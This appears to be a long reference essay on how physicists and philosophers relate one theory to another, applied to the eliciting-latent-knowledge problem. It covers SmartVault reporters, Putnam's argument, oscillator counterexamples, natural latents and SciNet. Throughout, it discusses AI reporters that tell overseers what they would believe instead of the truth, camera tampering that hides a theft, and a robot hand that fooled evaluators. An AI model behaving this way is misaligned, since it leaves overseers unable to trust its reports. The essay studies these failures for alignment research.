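Approximations are a problem for Nagel's account because it requires the old theory to be deduced from the new one. Galileo held that a falling body near the ground has constant acceleration, but Newton's theory implies that the acceleration varies with distance from the Earth's centre. The two contradict each other, so Galileo's law can't be validly deduced from Newton's theory. Kenneth Schaffner therefore required only that one deduce a corrected version of the old theory that is strongly analogous to the original, but critics found "strongly analogous" too vague. A proof about the predictor could likewise show only that the predictor's model contains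 something close to human physics, and someone would have to decide how close it needs to be.

John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim dropped the requirement that the two theories' quantities be linked. They required, roughly, that the new theory explain every observation the old one explained, and do so more systematically. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the replacement of phlogiston by oxygen as a case that meets only this standard. A predictor that forecasts camera footage better than human physics does could also meet it without providing any translation. The phlogiston case also shows that a better theory sometimes has nothing that corresponds to a term in the old one.

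Physicists more often describe reduction as taking a limit. In special relativity, a body of rest mass $m_0$ and speed $v$ has momentum $\gamma m_0 v$, where

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-v^2/c^2}}.$$

Even at a tenth of the speed of light, $\gamma$ is only about 1.005. At everyday speeds it is so close to 1 that the formula gives Newton's $m_0 v$. Even this simple limit can be interpreted in several ways. One can let the speed of light $c$ go to infinity, but *Inter-Theory Relations in Physics* (2018) objects that $c$ is a constant, so the limit is not physically realistic. One can instead require that two observers move slowly relative to each other, but relativistic effects can still arise. For example, the observers can disagree about which of two events came first if the events are far enough apart. *An Observer's View on Relativity* (2018) criticises the standard derivations for relying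 on a choice of coordinates instead of geometric structures.

Rosaler (2018), in *The Geometry of Reduction*, offers a definition that comes closest to what the brute-force approach needs. He compares two models of a single system. The low-level model has states $x_l$, the high-level model has states $x_h$, and a bridge function $B$ turns a low-level state into a high-level one. For a ball, $B$ might take the positions of all its molecules and return its centre of mass. One starts the high-level model in the state $B(x_l(0))$ and lets both models run. The reduction holds if

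$$\left|\,x_h(t) - B(x_l(t))\,\right| < 2\delta \quad \text{for } 0 \le t < T.$$

Here $\delta$ is the error with which the high-level model is known to describe the real system, and $T$ is how long it stays that accurate. The factor of 2 appears because two descriptions each within $\delta$ of the truth can differ by up to $2\delta$. The condition means that translating and then predicting should give nearly the same result as predicting and then translating. De Blanc's pair of maps between ontologies had to satisfy a similar condition.

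The condition usually holds only in part of the low-level model's range. To get Newtonian mechanics from quantum mechanics, Rosaler takes $B$ to be the average position and momentum of a particle's wave packet. This works until the packet spreads so much that it is no longer narrow compared with the distances over which the forces vary.

### Whether reductions are canonical

None of these definitions requires the bridge to be unique. Philosophers also disagree about how to define reduction. Thomas Nickles distinguished reductions that explain one theory by another from those that recover an old theory as a limit of its successor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several later writers who also doubt that one model fits every case.

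There are fewer completed derivations of one theory from another than textbooks suggest. Michael Berry, quoted in *From the two notions of paradigm and reduction between theories* (2020), wrote that physicists have worked out in detail how one theory contains another in only a few cases. He blamed singular limits, where behaviour at the limit differs in kind from behaviour on the way to it. For example, boiling in thermodynamics involves a sudden jump in certain quantities, but in statistical mechanics these quantities change smoothly for any finite number of molecules and jump only when the number is infinite. Many philosophers reply that a very large finite number gives approximately the same behaviour, so thermodynamics still reduces to statistical mechanics.

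Two theories can share equations but differ in what those equations describe. *Editorial Note to: On the Newtonian Limit of Einstein's Theory of Gravitation* (2019), which introduces a paper by the physicist Jürgen Ehlers, gives the example of an expanding, uniform cloud of dust. The same equations, with the same solutions, govern the cloud in general relativity and in Newtonian cosmology. In general relativity they describe space expanding, while in Newtonian cosmology they describe a fluid spreading out through a space that does not change. Someone who found these equations inside a network could not tell from them alone which theory the network represented, or whether it represented only one of them.

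According to *From Mass to Energy-Momentum* (2026), mismatches are routine when one theory replaces another, and the reduction of Newtonian gravity to general relativity is an instructive example. The paper cites Eleanor Knox and David Wallace, who treat this reduction in a functionalist way. Roughly, functionalists identify a quantity by the role it plays, so something in Einstein's theory counts as the gravitational potential if it does what Newton's potential did. This approach allows considerable mismatch between the theories, but makes it important to specify which roles count.

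However, there is some evidence that correct bridges tend to converge. Rosaler derives the Newtonian description of a charged particle from relativistic quantum mechanics by two routes, one through ordinary quantum mechanics and one through classical relativity. He shows that the two routes agree wherever both apply, as they must. This is a single example, though, and physicists knew both endpoints in advance.

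He also denies that mathematics alone can settle whether a reduction holds, because one must measure where the old theory succeeds and how accurately. I think this is the main difficulty for the brute-force approach, and it is often easy to miss in the history of physics. Physicists never had to guess which quantity in relativity was position, because they measured position with much the same instruments before and after 1905. The predictor's variables come with no such connection to measuring instruments.

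### Interpretations that make every answer true

Logicians can describe precisely what goes wrong without that connection. In their terms, the teacher's answers are a set of sentences, the predictor's internal state is a collection of objects, and a reporter works like a dictionary that assigns some part of the network to each word. A sentence is true under an interpretation if it is true once every word has its assigned meaning. Training selects a dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true in this sense, but many dictionaries may do so, including one in which "diamond" stands for the network's representation of eggs. This is possible because adjusting the dictionary can make the answers true without any check against the world. The larger the network is relative to the set of answers, the more room there is for such adjustments.

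A reporter could produce a suitable dictionary on demand by working out what the teacher would say, then building an interpretation of the network under which that answer is true. Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation, and logicians have procedures for constructing one. Such a reporter would translate from the predictor's state but give the same answers as a human simulator, so requiring the reporter to translate would not be enough to rule out those answers.

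The argument descends from one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made about language in the late 1970s and early 1980s. He used it against the view that words latch on to one particular set of things in a world independent of our minds. One version shuffles the objects. Let $h$ be any one-to-one map from the objects in the world to themselves. Let each name refer to $h(a)$ where it used to refer to $a$, and let each predicate $P$ be replaced by a $P'$ such that

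$$P'(h(a)) \iff P(a).$$

Every sentence then keeps its truth value. If $h$ swaps the diamond with an egg in the kitchen, "the diamond is in the vault" is now about the egg, but "in the vault" also changes meaning, so the sentence is still true exactly when the real diamond is in the real vault.

This version is harmless for the SmartVault, since the owner would still get correct answers. The problem comes from Putnam's other version, in which he argues that if a theory is consistent and passes every observational test, and the world contains enough things, some interpretation will make the theory true. That interpretation has to agree with the tests, but it need not match the facts beyond them. Likewise, a dictionary chosen only to fit the teacher's answers need not be correct when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

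One reply to Putnam is that causes fix reference. "Diamond" refers to diamonds because diamonds, and not eggs, led people to use the word. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the theory, and that "causes" can be reinterpreted like every other word. His critics responded that he had misread them, because on their view reference is fixed by causation itself, not by anybody's theory of causation. An experimenter can use the critics' point by removing the diamond and watching which part of the network's state changes. Removing the diamond is an act in the world, so the choice of dictionary can't alter it.

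David Lewis replied in 1984 that some things are more eligible than others to be what a word means because they belong to natural kinds, while the shuffled meanings are arbitrary groupings. The counterpart in machine learning is to prefer simple translators. But Christiano and colleagues showed that this preference can select a human simulator when the correct translation is complicated enough. Concepts that are natural for the predictor may also be unnatural for people.

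What a word refers to may also depend on its history. "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and others passed the name on. Researchers could likewise follow each part of a network from the point in training when it first appears, while the network is still simple enough to understand. ARC's plan to record structure as it forms would provide such a history. Researchers could also train the reporter on the work of people who take networks apart and explain the pieces, so that it learns to attend to how the predictor works. The reporter would copy these people's mistakes, but the predictor's structure would at least constrain its answers.

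More data also helps if the same dictionary has to work for every question. Few things have exactly the same structure, so most accidental matches should fail as more questions are added. Putnam's argument does not establish how quickly this happens, but one can calculate it for a physical system.

### An oscillator with several translations

The following example is this reference's own illustration. A weight on a spring moves back and forth without friction. In suitable units, its position $x$ and momentum $p$ obey

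$$\frac{dx}{dt} = p, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = -x.$$

Suppose that a network predicts this motion perfectly and stores $x$ and $p$ as two numbers, but the people examining it don't know which is which. A translator takes the two numbers and reports a position $X$ and a momentum $P$. The correct one reports $X = x$ and $P = p$. Consider another that reports

$$X = p, \qquad P = -x.$$

The translator's reported position $X = p$ and momentum $P = -x$ satisfy $dX/dt = dp/dt = -x = P$ and $dP/dt = -dx/dt = -p = -X$. These are the same equations the weight obeys, so translating and then predicting gives exactly the same result as predicting and then translating. But when the weight is at $x = 1$ and momentarily still, with $p = 0$, the translator reports position 0.

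A translator that reports the momentum $p$ as the position of an oscillating weight is reporting where the weight will be a quarter of a cycle later. Similar errors are possible in any deterministic system whose laws stay the same over time. If a translator always gives the state ten seconds from now, its reports will obey the right equations but be wrong about the present, unless nothing changes. A proof that the reports follow the laws of human physics therefore cannot single out the correct translation, which weakens the argument that there must be one canonical match. Functionalism doesn't help either if it counts only roles inside the system, because $p$ plays the role of position perfectly.

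A single label is enough to repair this, provided that the translator is linear. Every linear translator that obeys the equations has the form

$$X = ax + bp, \qquad P = -bx + ap$$

for some constants $a$ and $b$. If somebody measures the weight's position and momentum once and finds $(x_0, p_0)$, a correct translator must satisfy $ax_0 + bp_0 = x_0$ and $-bx_0 + ap_0 = p_0$. Unless the weight was at rest in the middle, the only solution is $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, which is the correct translator. If the label gives only the position, two labels are needed, and they must not be a whole number of half-cycles apart.

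Without the restriction to linear translators, even unlimited labels may not be enough. Let $r = \sqrt{x^2 + p^2}$, which is the amplitude of the swing and stays constant as the weight moves. Now take a translator that rotates the state by an angle $\theta$ that depends on $r$:

$$X = x\cos\theta(r) + p\sin\theta(r), \qquad P = -x\sin\theta(r) + p\cos\theta(r),$$

$$\theta(r) = 0 \text{ for } r \le 1, \qquad \theta(r) = \tfrac{\pi}{2}(r-1) \text{ for } r > 1.$$

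The angle is constant during a run, so the reports satisfy the equations exactly. Up to amplitude 1, this translator is identical to the correct one and matches every label anyone could collect in that range. By amplitude 2, it has become the quarter-cycle translator.

| True state $(x, p)$ | Position reported by the correct translator | By the quarter-cycle translator | By the amplitude-dependent translator |
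|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(2, 0)$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Something similar to the formula for $\theta$ arises naturally with a pendulum. A pendulum about a metre long takes two seconds to complete a small swing and somewhat longer for a large one. Suppose a translator reports the angle the pendulum will have exactly one small-swing period later, instead of its current angle. For swings of up to 10 degrees, the error is never more than about 0.1 degrees, because the pendulum will be almost back where it was. If someone releases the pendulum from 90 degrees, the translator reports about 54 degrees at the moment of release. People who had labelled only small swings, to the nearest degree, would have almost no chance of noticing the error.

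Some changes to the system expose the wrong translators. With friction, a swing that starts at amplitude 2 dies down until it enters the labelled range. A translator that is correct in that range and obeys the equations throughout must also have been correct earlier, because each later state can come from only one earlier state. The labels' usefulness for unfamiliar cases therefore depends on whether those cases develop into familiar ones. A theft hidden by a faked camera feed becomes a familiar case if the feed eventually fails and the owner sees an empty pedestal, but not if the deception lasts.

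An experimenter can also hit the weight. A sharp blow immediately changes the weight's momentum but not its position, whereas the position reported by the quarter-cycle translator jumps. A blow of known strength can take the weight from amplitude 1 to amplitude 2, which in effect supplies a label outside the original range. Using blows in this way applies the causal reply to Putnam. It works because the experimenter can describe the blow in human terms. The vault's owner could likewise describe a clumsy theft, but not tampering that relies on unknown physics.

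### When familiar cases settle unfamiliar ones

In the oscillator, a linear translator that is right for small swings is also right for large ones, so deriving a correct translation depends largely on assuming linearity. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop a general theory around this assumption. They consider feedback from people who misunderstand the AI's behaviour. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand approved because they thought it was grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. Someone who knew what the evaluators believed could conclude that they like grasping and reward actual grasping instead.

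Lang and Forré represent an ontology as a function $\lambda$ that takes a course of events $\xi$ and returns a list of numbers, one for the strength of each feature that the person cares about. A second ontology $\hat\lambda$, such as a network's internal state, uses a different list. A linear ontology translation is a linear map $\Psi$ with

$$\Psi(\hat\lambda(\xi)) = \lambda(\xi) \quad \text{for every possible } \xi.$$

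People don't always see which features are present, so the theory also includes a function $\epsilon$ that gives the features a person *believes* are present after an observation $o$. The translation is belief-compatible if it maps the network's version of these beliefs, $\hat\epsilon(o)$, to the person's, $\epsilon(o)$.

They then ask when feedback on a limited set of observations determines how the person would value every course of events. They assume that the value is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights. The feedback settles everything if one can write the true features of each course of events as a combination of believed ones:

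$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_{o} Z_{\xi o}\,\epsilon(o).$$

The value of $\xi$ is then the same combination of the person's ratings. This result concerns what people value, but similar algebra applies to the translation. If the network's states in correctly labelled cases span all the states it can be in, the labels determine a linear $\Psi$ for all of them. For the oscillator, two labelled states would be enough even if nobody knew the equations, as long as neither was a multiple of the other.

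One of their examples shows how the condition can fail. A person rates four blocks of computer code, and believes that they have the following features:

| Code block | Vulnerability | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Block D contains a vulnerability that the person misses, so the first column is all zeros and the ratings carry no information about how the person feels about vulnerabilities. Values inferred from these ratings could end up rewarding vulnerabilities. If we add a fifth block with a vulnerability that the person notices, the ratings determine all four weights, even though the person still misjudges block D. The inference requires knowing what the person believed about D, even if that belief was wrong.

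This is more encouraging than the amplitude-dependent translator, because people can be fooled in many cases and still provide enough information. But Lang and Forré point out that their sufficient condition requires people to recognise, at least some of the time, each bad feature that could ever occur. Christiano and colleagues worried about tampering that no human concept covers, and the column for that kind of tampering would stay at zero however many cases people rated.

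Nobody has a complete list of the features people use, so Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained network in its place. The network's ontology need not match the human one, as long as a belief-compatible linear translation to the human one exists. They are optimistic because research finds human concepts encoded linearly in language models, and they assume a much more capable model would have all the relevant ones. To stand in for people's beliefs, the network would also need to have the same blind spots. They propose prompting it to think like a typical human evaluator, or using a version from earlier in training that might make similar mistakes, and call this the most speculative part of the plan. They did not test the plan, but offer it as an idea for future experiments.

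Knowledge of symmetries can make up for missing labels. In another of their examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid in which one square has a button. The person watches from below and cannot tell the upper row from the lower one. A reward that favours pressing the button in one position and penalises pressing it in the mirror-image position would cancel out in all the feedback, so the feedback cannot rule it out. If one assumes that the person doesn't care which way round the scene is, and that only pressing the button can earn a reward, the feedback completely determines the person's values.

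That assumption is reasonable for a button, but not in every case. If a plan replaced the diamond with its exact mirror image, down to the arrangement of the atoms, the owner would have no reason to object. But if a robotic surgeon did the same to a dog, every organ would look healthy, yet the dog would starve because its mirror-image enzymes could not digest ordinary food. Rotating the diamond or the dog would do no harm. A translator that had learned from ordinary cases to ignore orientation would have to learn that mirroring matters for dogs, and someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules could not have labelled a case to teach it that.

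## The case that physics rehearses only the easy part

The correct translator for the oscillator can be written in one line, but there may be no formula of any length that connects a superhuman AI's concepts to ours. Someone could therefore accept every result from physical systems like the oscillator and still doubt that practicing on them will help us translate those concepts. Christiano and colleagues come close to this view, although they take many of their examples from physics.

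Christiano and colleagues describe two deep mismatches between how people and an AI might model physics. In one, people model the world using rigid bodies, Newtonian fluids and "complicated stuff we don't quite understand", while the AI models it as atoms in empty space. In the other, people use the standard model of particle physics, while the AI models reality as vibrating strings. The researchers find this a useful mental picture and a good source of simplified examples, but they don't think such a mismatch is very likely.

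In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues add two reasons why it might be manageable if it did occur. First, physics is an unusually good candidate for a subject where science outcompetes gradient descent, and missing concepts are a problem only because science might be less efficient. They mention in particular the work of tracking how new structures implement old ones. A physicist who discovers atoms also works out how atoms make up a solid body, and so obtains a translation along with the theory. Second, the correct translation could probably be picked out fairly easily with suitable regularization, which means adding a penalty during training to choose between reporters that fit the labels equally well.

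These are judgements in a footnote, which gives no detailed argument for them. If they are right, success in physics is weak evidence about other subjects, because physics is where we would expect translation to go well.

### Mismatches that are not about levels

An AI might also use higher-level concepts than people do. Christiano and colleagues imagine one that makes long-term predictions from alien principles about memes and sociology, without referring to any individual's beliefs or preferences. Someone could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals, and the AI ought to predict well what individuals say. But an overseer might ask whether the people affected by a plan had agreed to it, and the AI may never have represented that separately. A model that describes the world as atoms is easier in this respect, because the positions of the atoms at least determine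 where the diamond is.

Christiano and colleagues worry far more about "messy" mismatches, which nobody could cleanly describe as a difference of level. They sketch three possibilities. The AI's heuristics about how to think might be interwoven with its beliefs about the world. For example, a predictor might have no variable for "the door is locked", only a heuristic that devotes no computation to plans that go through that door. The AI might look at familiar structures in a dual way. Or it might reason directly from a tangle of correlations that captures important regularities but has no hierarchy. For example, it could predict future footage from thousands of faint cues without any intermediate variable for "robber".

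People can use physics to practice working with the dual descriptions. For example, engineers describe a sound either by the air pressure at each moment or by the strength of each frequency, and an exact formula connects the two. It is harder to see what anyone could learn about the other two sketches from studying a pendulum.

There is little evidence for messy mismatches. Christiano and colleagues point to large language models, where by 2021 researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. These models might mostly use human concepts that nobody has found yet, or some of their computation might be alien and have no short explanation. An undecoded network looks much the same in either case. Christiano and colleagues consider the optimistic stories plausible, but suspect that they reflect a lack of imagination.

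A messy mismatch would also make it unclear what a correct translation is. Christiano and colleagues say they cannot specify exactly what the map $\tau$ from the predictor's variables to human ones should do, or why it should exist. Their intuition is that both models predict well because both correspond to reality, so $\tau$ should go from the predictor's variables to reality and then to the human ones. An experimenter with a simulated pendulum knows both steps. But if a predictor works only as a whole, its individual parts may not correspond to anything, in which case the first step fails.

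Parts of physics are messy too. A reader of *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), alignment researcher John Wentworth's report on his own work, commented that nobody can explain intuitively why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C. A simulation of the molecules gives the right number, and people can understand its code, but a diagram of the causes would need "a zillion arrows". Another reader thought that heuristics might at least explain why the figure is −98°C rather than −108°C. Experimenters could use quantities like this to make the exercise harder, since they would know the right answer without having a short explanation of it.

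### Why the Alignment Research Center designs for the worst case

A failure in even an unlikely world counts against a method, so Christiano and colleagues can use deep physical mismatches as counterexamples without expecting them to happen.

Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they don't trust a method merely because it works on present systems. In their experience, people who are optimistic about alignment expect either that eliciting latent knowledge will turn out to be easy, even for arbitrarily intelligent AI, or that people can make do with weaker systems, whose work they can check piece by piece, until those systems help find something better. Either belief could be true, but both depend on how future networks turn out, and Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the network.

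They also explain how success on present systems could mislead. A method that works only when the predictor's Bayes net has fewer than $10^9$ parameters might keep working on a realistic, messy network of up to $10^{12}$ parameters, because most of those parameters do not belong to any single model of the world. It would still fail on larger networks.

Trying to understand networks by taking them apart runs into a similar difficulty. If a single neuron represents whether the diamond is in the room, people can find it and check how it relates to other neurons. This is harder when a human concept is a very complicated function of the network's internals, especially if describing that function takes more information than describing the predictor. An interpreter then has so much freedom that she can invent the structure she was looking for, just as a flexible enough dictionary can make any consistent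 set of answers true. Successes on small physics networks would not test whether people can handle such cases, because the function there may be simple.

Working on paper also lets researchers examine many training methods in the time it takes to implement one, and study failures that present models are too weak to show. But a standard this strict may be impossible to meet. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. A method that fails the standard may still work in practice.

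### Penalties that fail in physics

The optimism about regularization in the footnote is harder to accept because Christiano and colleagues use physics to defeat several specific penalties.

A penalty on complexity can fail when the translator has to work through many layers of physics, but Christiano and colleagues concede that their example of this is not particularly realistic. The example also can't be extended forever, because the physical world has finite complexity.

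A penalty on computation time might favor the direct translator, which can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, over the human simulator, which has to make its own. But if the predictor has $10^{13}$ nodes, the translator may have to look at a great many of them to answer almost any question, which could cancel that advantage. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less decisive than the others, because they think a well-designed dataset, with inference problems hard enough to slow the simulator down, might still favor the translator.

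They also consider penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A translator depends on details of one predictor. For instance, it might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether the 38th and 187th nodes are equal, which would be meaningless in another network. A human simulator needs only the actions and the footage, so it works with any predictor that represents these in the same way. If $N(R)$ is the number of predictors with which reporter $R$ gives plausible answers, one can add $\log N(R)$ to the penalty on complexity.

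A human simulator can get around this by memorising the predictor and talking nonsense whenever it finds a different one. It then works with exactly one predictor, so $\log N(R) = 0$. Write $K(\cdot)$ for the length of the shortest description of something, $M$ for the predictor and $H$ for the human's way of drawing conclusions. The translator's total penalty is at least $K(\tau)$, and the memorising simulator's is roughly $K(H) + K(M)$. Training therefore selects the simulator whenever

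$$K(H) + K(M) < K(\tau).$$

For a typical large network, $K(M)$ is enormous, so the translator is favored. But a predictor that models low-level physics may consist of a few simple laws applied to a vast number of atoms. In that case $K(M)$ is small, while $\tau$ may still be long.

One weak point in this counterexample is that a good predictor also needs to know which arrangements of atoms are likely at the start, including arrangements that amount to people, and that takes a lot of information. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this rescues the penalty, because either reporter would account for the human part of the predictor equally well, but they do not consider the question completely settled.

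Christiano and colleagues have another idea for shortening the translator. If the predictor reasons about quarks, the reporter doesn't need to contain a full definition of diamond in terms of quarks. It could contain a few facts about diamond, such as that it is rare, hard, sparkly and found in the Earth's mantle, and then search for the configuration of quarks that fits everything people know about diamond. But a human simulator fits what people know equally well, so the search would have to be restricted to rule it out. They don't know whether a suitable restriction exists.

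### People in the game of life

An appendix to the report makes the argument more precise with the game of life, the grid of live and dead cells in which ARC later looked for gliders. Here the observers see only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 region. They have never heard of cells, and explain the counts with a short list of objects:

| Object | Count | Behaviour | How it arises |
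|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6–8 | Flickers | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally at speed 1 | Active emits it on 2% of steps |
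| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column at speed 2 | Active emits it on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are catch-all terms for whatever confuses the observers. D is the glider, which the observers know only as a count of five that moves.

The predictor has learned the true rules. It considers possible histories $c$ of the whole grid, discards those that conflict with the observations $o$, and gives the rest probabilities $P(c \mid o)$. Suppose someone asks how likely it is that object $k$ is at location $\ell$ at time $t$. The two reporters compute

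$$R_{\text{direct}} = \sum_c P(c \mid o)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the cell pattern for } k \text{ is at } \ell \text{ at time } t \text{ in } c],$$

$$R_{\text{sim}} = \sum_c P(c \mid o)\,P_H(k \text{ is at } \ell \text{ at time } t \mid \text{the counts } c \text{ produces}).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and $P_H$ is the probability that a human observer would give. The direct translator checks the grid for the pattern, while the human simulator reduces the grid to counts and computes what an observer would conclude from them.

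The direct translator has to store the cell pattern for each object, and the human simulator has to store the observers' rules for how objects behave. The pattern for a five-cell glider is tiny, but Christiano and colleagues ask what happens if the objects people care about consist of more and more cells. The translator then grows in proportion to the number of cells, while the observers' rules grow more slowly. The translator's computing time also grows faster, because it has to check every cell, whereas the observers' measurements become coarser as objects get larger. For large enough objects, the human simulator may be both simpler and faster than the direct translator.

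Suppose the observers' rules take a million bits to write down. At one bit per cell, a single object would need a pattern of more than a million cells, a full 1,000-by-1,000 square, before the translator became longer than the rules.

The comparison assumes that the pattern has no shorter description, which is often false in physics. A diamond's crystal repeats one small arrangement of carbon atoms, so its description stays short however large the diamond is, but a person's body does not repeat in this way. Whether physics is an easy case for a penalty therefore depends on what people ask about. An exercise that uses only crystals and pendulums would make penalties look better than they are. The appendix also gives a scaling argument rather than an experiment with trained networks.

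### Whether minds converge on the same concepts

Large mismatches may never arise if the natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth has developed, is true. According to this hypothesis, the structure of the world leads a wide range of minds to use roughly the same concepts. The map $\tau$ would then stay manageable.

Wentworth uses the example of a gas in a box. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their motion, so the uncertainty grows exponentially. After a fairly short time, the best available prediction depends only on conserved quantities, namely the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. He stresses that this holds whether the predictor is a human, an alien or a superintelligence.

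By a rough calculation, a molecule in ordinary air collides about seven times per nanosecond, and each collision multiplies an error in its direction by more than a hundred. An error of one part in $10^{30}$ therefore becomes as large as the quantity itself after about 15 collisions, or two nanoseconds. This largely answers the objection that a powerful enough AI would track every molecule. However, differences in temperature across a room take much longer to even out, and most of what people care about is not a gas at equilibrium.

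Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which a translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different hidden variables, $\Lambda^A$ and $\Lambda^B$. Each agent's variable has to account for everything that connects the two parts, so that they are independent once its value is known:

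$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda).$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this mediation. Alice's variable is a *natural latent* if it also satisfies redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work it out:

$$\Lambda^A = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately satisfies both conditions. You can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about one chunk by studying another that is far enough away.

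If Alice's variable $\Lambda^A$ is a natural latent, it must be a function of Bob's. $X_1$ and $X_2$ each reveal $\Lambda^A$, so Bob's variable must contain that shared information to account for what connects them. The converse also holds. Bob might use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his variable, since each satisfies mediation, and Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if her variable can be worked out from each part alone.

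The theorem survives small errors. If mediation fails by at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ bits and redundancy by at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, the uncertainty left about Alice's variable once Bob's is known satisfies

$$H(\Lambda^A \mid \Lambda^B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

For example, suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails, so redundancy fails by only 0.058 bits. Mediation holds exactly, because the tosses are independent once the bias is known. The bias therefore determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

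A looser version of natural latents allows randomness in how each part reveals the variable, but it gives weaker guarantees. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever a variable of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind does too. They have since noted in the online version of *Natural Latents* that the proof has a fatal flaw and the problem remains open.

This would help the SmartVault's owner only if she and the predictor made the same predictions about the two parts of the world, even though the predictor is useful because it predicts better than she does. The theorem allows for this to some extent, because the agents need not agree about everything else. The diamond's presence would also have to be redundant. It isn't if both parts are camera footage, since faked footage does not reveal whether the diamond is there. The parts could instead be pieces of matter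 inside the vault, but then the owner would have to match the AI's predictions about things she cannot see.

The approximate guarantee also applies only to the average error. If the camera footage is misleading in one case in 10,000, and in those cases the predictor's variable leaves a 50% chance that the diamond is there, the average error rises by only 0.0001 bits. But a planner that searches for good-looking footage could make such cases common.

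Finally, the theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that it is short or easy to find. If Bob's variable is $X_1$ itself, "translating" it means looking at $X_1$ and drawing a conclusion, which is what a human simulator does with footage. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have the hard work of figuring out which words refer to which natural latents, and that natural latents do not always exist.

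Another commenter on Wentworth's update objected that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that uses them. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for people but less so for an AI. If so, the hypothesis could hold for diamonds and temperatures but fail for much of what people value.

Wentworth says that natural latents explain a good deal about which information a model must pass around, but much less about how the model represents it. They may identify the variables that belong in a law without giving the law. He proposes training networks on data from real physical systems and looking for regularities in how they represent what they learn. If he is right, practice on physics is more valuable, because when people and networks share concepts but encode them differently, the main task left is to read unfamiliar encodings, and physics is a good place to learn how.

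### Whether science can keep up

Mismatches would also matter less if people could learn whatever the predictor knows by doing science with AI assistants. Reading the predictor's internal state would then save effort, but it would reveal only things that people could learn another way.

For this to work, science would have to be able to reach the predictor's level, and building honest assistants would have to take only slightly more resources than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues doubt that so few resources would be enough.

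People have arrived at very strange concepts, such as quantum fields, by ordinary science. But this history does not show that they can do so without using much more computation than it takes to train a network that predicts equally well, and physics is the subject in which Christiano and colleagues would expect science to do best. Experimenters could measure the difference by training a network to predict some physical quantity, then recording how much more computation AI assistants need to produce an equally accurate account that people can follow. The freezing points of liquids would be a more informative test than the motion of a pendulum, because no short law predicts them.

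## What networks trained on physical data turn out to contain

People can practise translation in physics only if some networks learn a correct law in an unfamiliar form. If a network trained on a pendulum stores the angle and the speed, there is nothing to translate. If it predicts well by using a collection of shortcuts, it contains no law to recover. Since 2018, several groups have looked inside networks trained on springs, orbits and molecules and reported both outcomes, along with a few cases that are harder to classify.

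### A network that had to summarise its observations

Physicists developed their present concepts through a series of theories, each of which grew out of an earlier one. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2020) asked whether a machine without that history would describe experiments in the same terms. Their network, SciNet, first described in 2018, has two halves. An encoder compresses a series of observations into a few numbers, each held by one "latent" neuron. A decoder receives those numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be at a given time, and answers it. The decoder gets information about the observations only through the latent neurons, so people can study those neurons without analysing the rest of the network.

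When Iten and colleagues trained SciNet on a damped pendulum, one latent neuron stored the frequency and another the damping factor, the same quantities textbooks use, while the spare neurons stayed at zero. But they also trained the latent neurons to be statistically independent, and they varied frequency and damping independently in the data. If the slow pendulums had always been the heavily damped ones, the same training would have favoured a different pair of numbers.

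In SciNet's best-known example, the network received simulated weekly observations of the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, covering Copernicus's lifetime, and had to predict later angles. The values of its two latent neurons could change from week to week only by adding a fixed amount. The neurons came to store combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the *Sun*.

The restriction on how the numbers could change does most of the work here. The simulation used circular orbits, so seen from the Sun, Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7. Seen from Earth, Mars moves unevenly and goes backwards for a while about every 26 months, which no fixed weekly amount can reproduce. If $\phi_E$ and $\phi_M$ are the angles seen from the Sun, then any mixture

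$$r = a\,\phi_E + b\,\phi_M + c$$

advances by $6.9a + 3.7b$ degrees every week. Nothing in the training favoured the pure angles over the mixtures, and SciNet stored mixtures.

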